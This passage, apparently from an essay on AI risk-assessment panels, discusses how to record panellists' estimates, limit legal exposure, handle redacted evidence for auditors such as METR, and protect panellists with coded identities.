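These were senior officials whose remarks would eventually be published under their own names, so the effects may be smaller on an AI panel whose record goes only to an auditor. Still, the study suggests recording written estimates and discussion differently. The panel should keep panellists' estimates and reasons in full, because they write these alone and scrutiny should encourage them to prepare. It could skip the transcript of the discussion and note only new facts and changes to the meaning of the question. The auditor wouldn't hear a chair putting pressure on colleagues,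 but could see, for example, that four revised estimates had all moved towards the chair's first one.

### Lawsuits and secrets

A panellist's written comment, such as "This is a 4, and my team warned about it in May", helps the auditor but might also help a plaintiff. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, could be just as valuable to someone suing or prosecuting the company. This gives laboratories a reason to prefer open discussion, which leaves the smallest record of the four formats.

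Having a company's lawyers run the panel may keep its papers out of court, but may also keep them from the auditor. A law that protects the panel's ratings and reasons but not the underlying logs would be better. A 2005 US law offers a model from medicine. It keeps most safety analyses that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, while leaving patients' medical records available. Until AI laboratories have something similar, panellists can reduce the legal risk by recording the facts behind each rating without guessing who was to blame.

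Some evidence would help an attacker and has to stay secret. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal review team the full text of its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts. The company's standing rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now include sections on redactions and external review.

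Redaction works only for text that was already in the report. In the February 2026 case, the survey questions and the internal monitoring data were never in the published version, and METR didn't review whether leaving them out was appropriate. A panel can avoid this gap by publishing an index of all its evidence, including the secret items, with a line on why each is secret. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, so that an auditor who opens the file later can check that it is the one the panel used.

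The record should also show how independent the auditor was. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February review, but it didn't use the veto or redact anything. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants Anthropic to be able to redact future reviews but not block them, which would be a clear improvement.

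### Coded identities

Cooke's first condition includes the experts' names, yet he and Goossens offer other researchers the data from their 45 panels only in anonymous form. The two positions are compatible if reviewers see a version of the record with names and the public sees one without them.

Under such a scheme, each panellist gets a code, such as P3, and the panel's file shows P3's estimates, reasons and broad type of employer. An outside body, perhaps a law firm or a university, holds the list that connects codes to names, along with each person's declaration of interests. The laboratory and the outside body agree in advance who may open the list and when, perhaps under a court order or when an auditor finds a pattern that needs explaining.

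The key holder can answer many of an auditor's questions without naming anyone, such as whether panellists who own shares in the laboratory gave lower ratings, or whether P3 reports to the chair. The key holder can also keep panellists' accuracy scores under their codes.

This scheme protects panellists from their managers only if the laboratory doesn't hold a copy of the list. The facilitator may need the list during the panel to check a claim of expertise or chase a late answer, so an outside facilitator should hand it over at the end and delete their own copy.

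Colleagues on a small panel can recognise one another's remarks even when codes replace their names. Using the same codes on every panel makes this easier because each new file adds clues. The laboratory could issue new codes for each panel and let only the key holder link them. The auditor would work from the complete file, while the public version could omit the codes and list the ratings in numerical order, with paraphrased reasons below the list. Readers would still see that the ratings were 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, but not which one came from an engineer whose manager chaired the panel.
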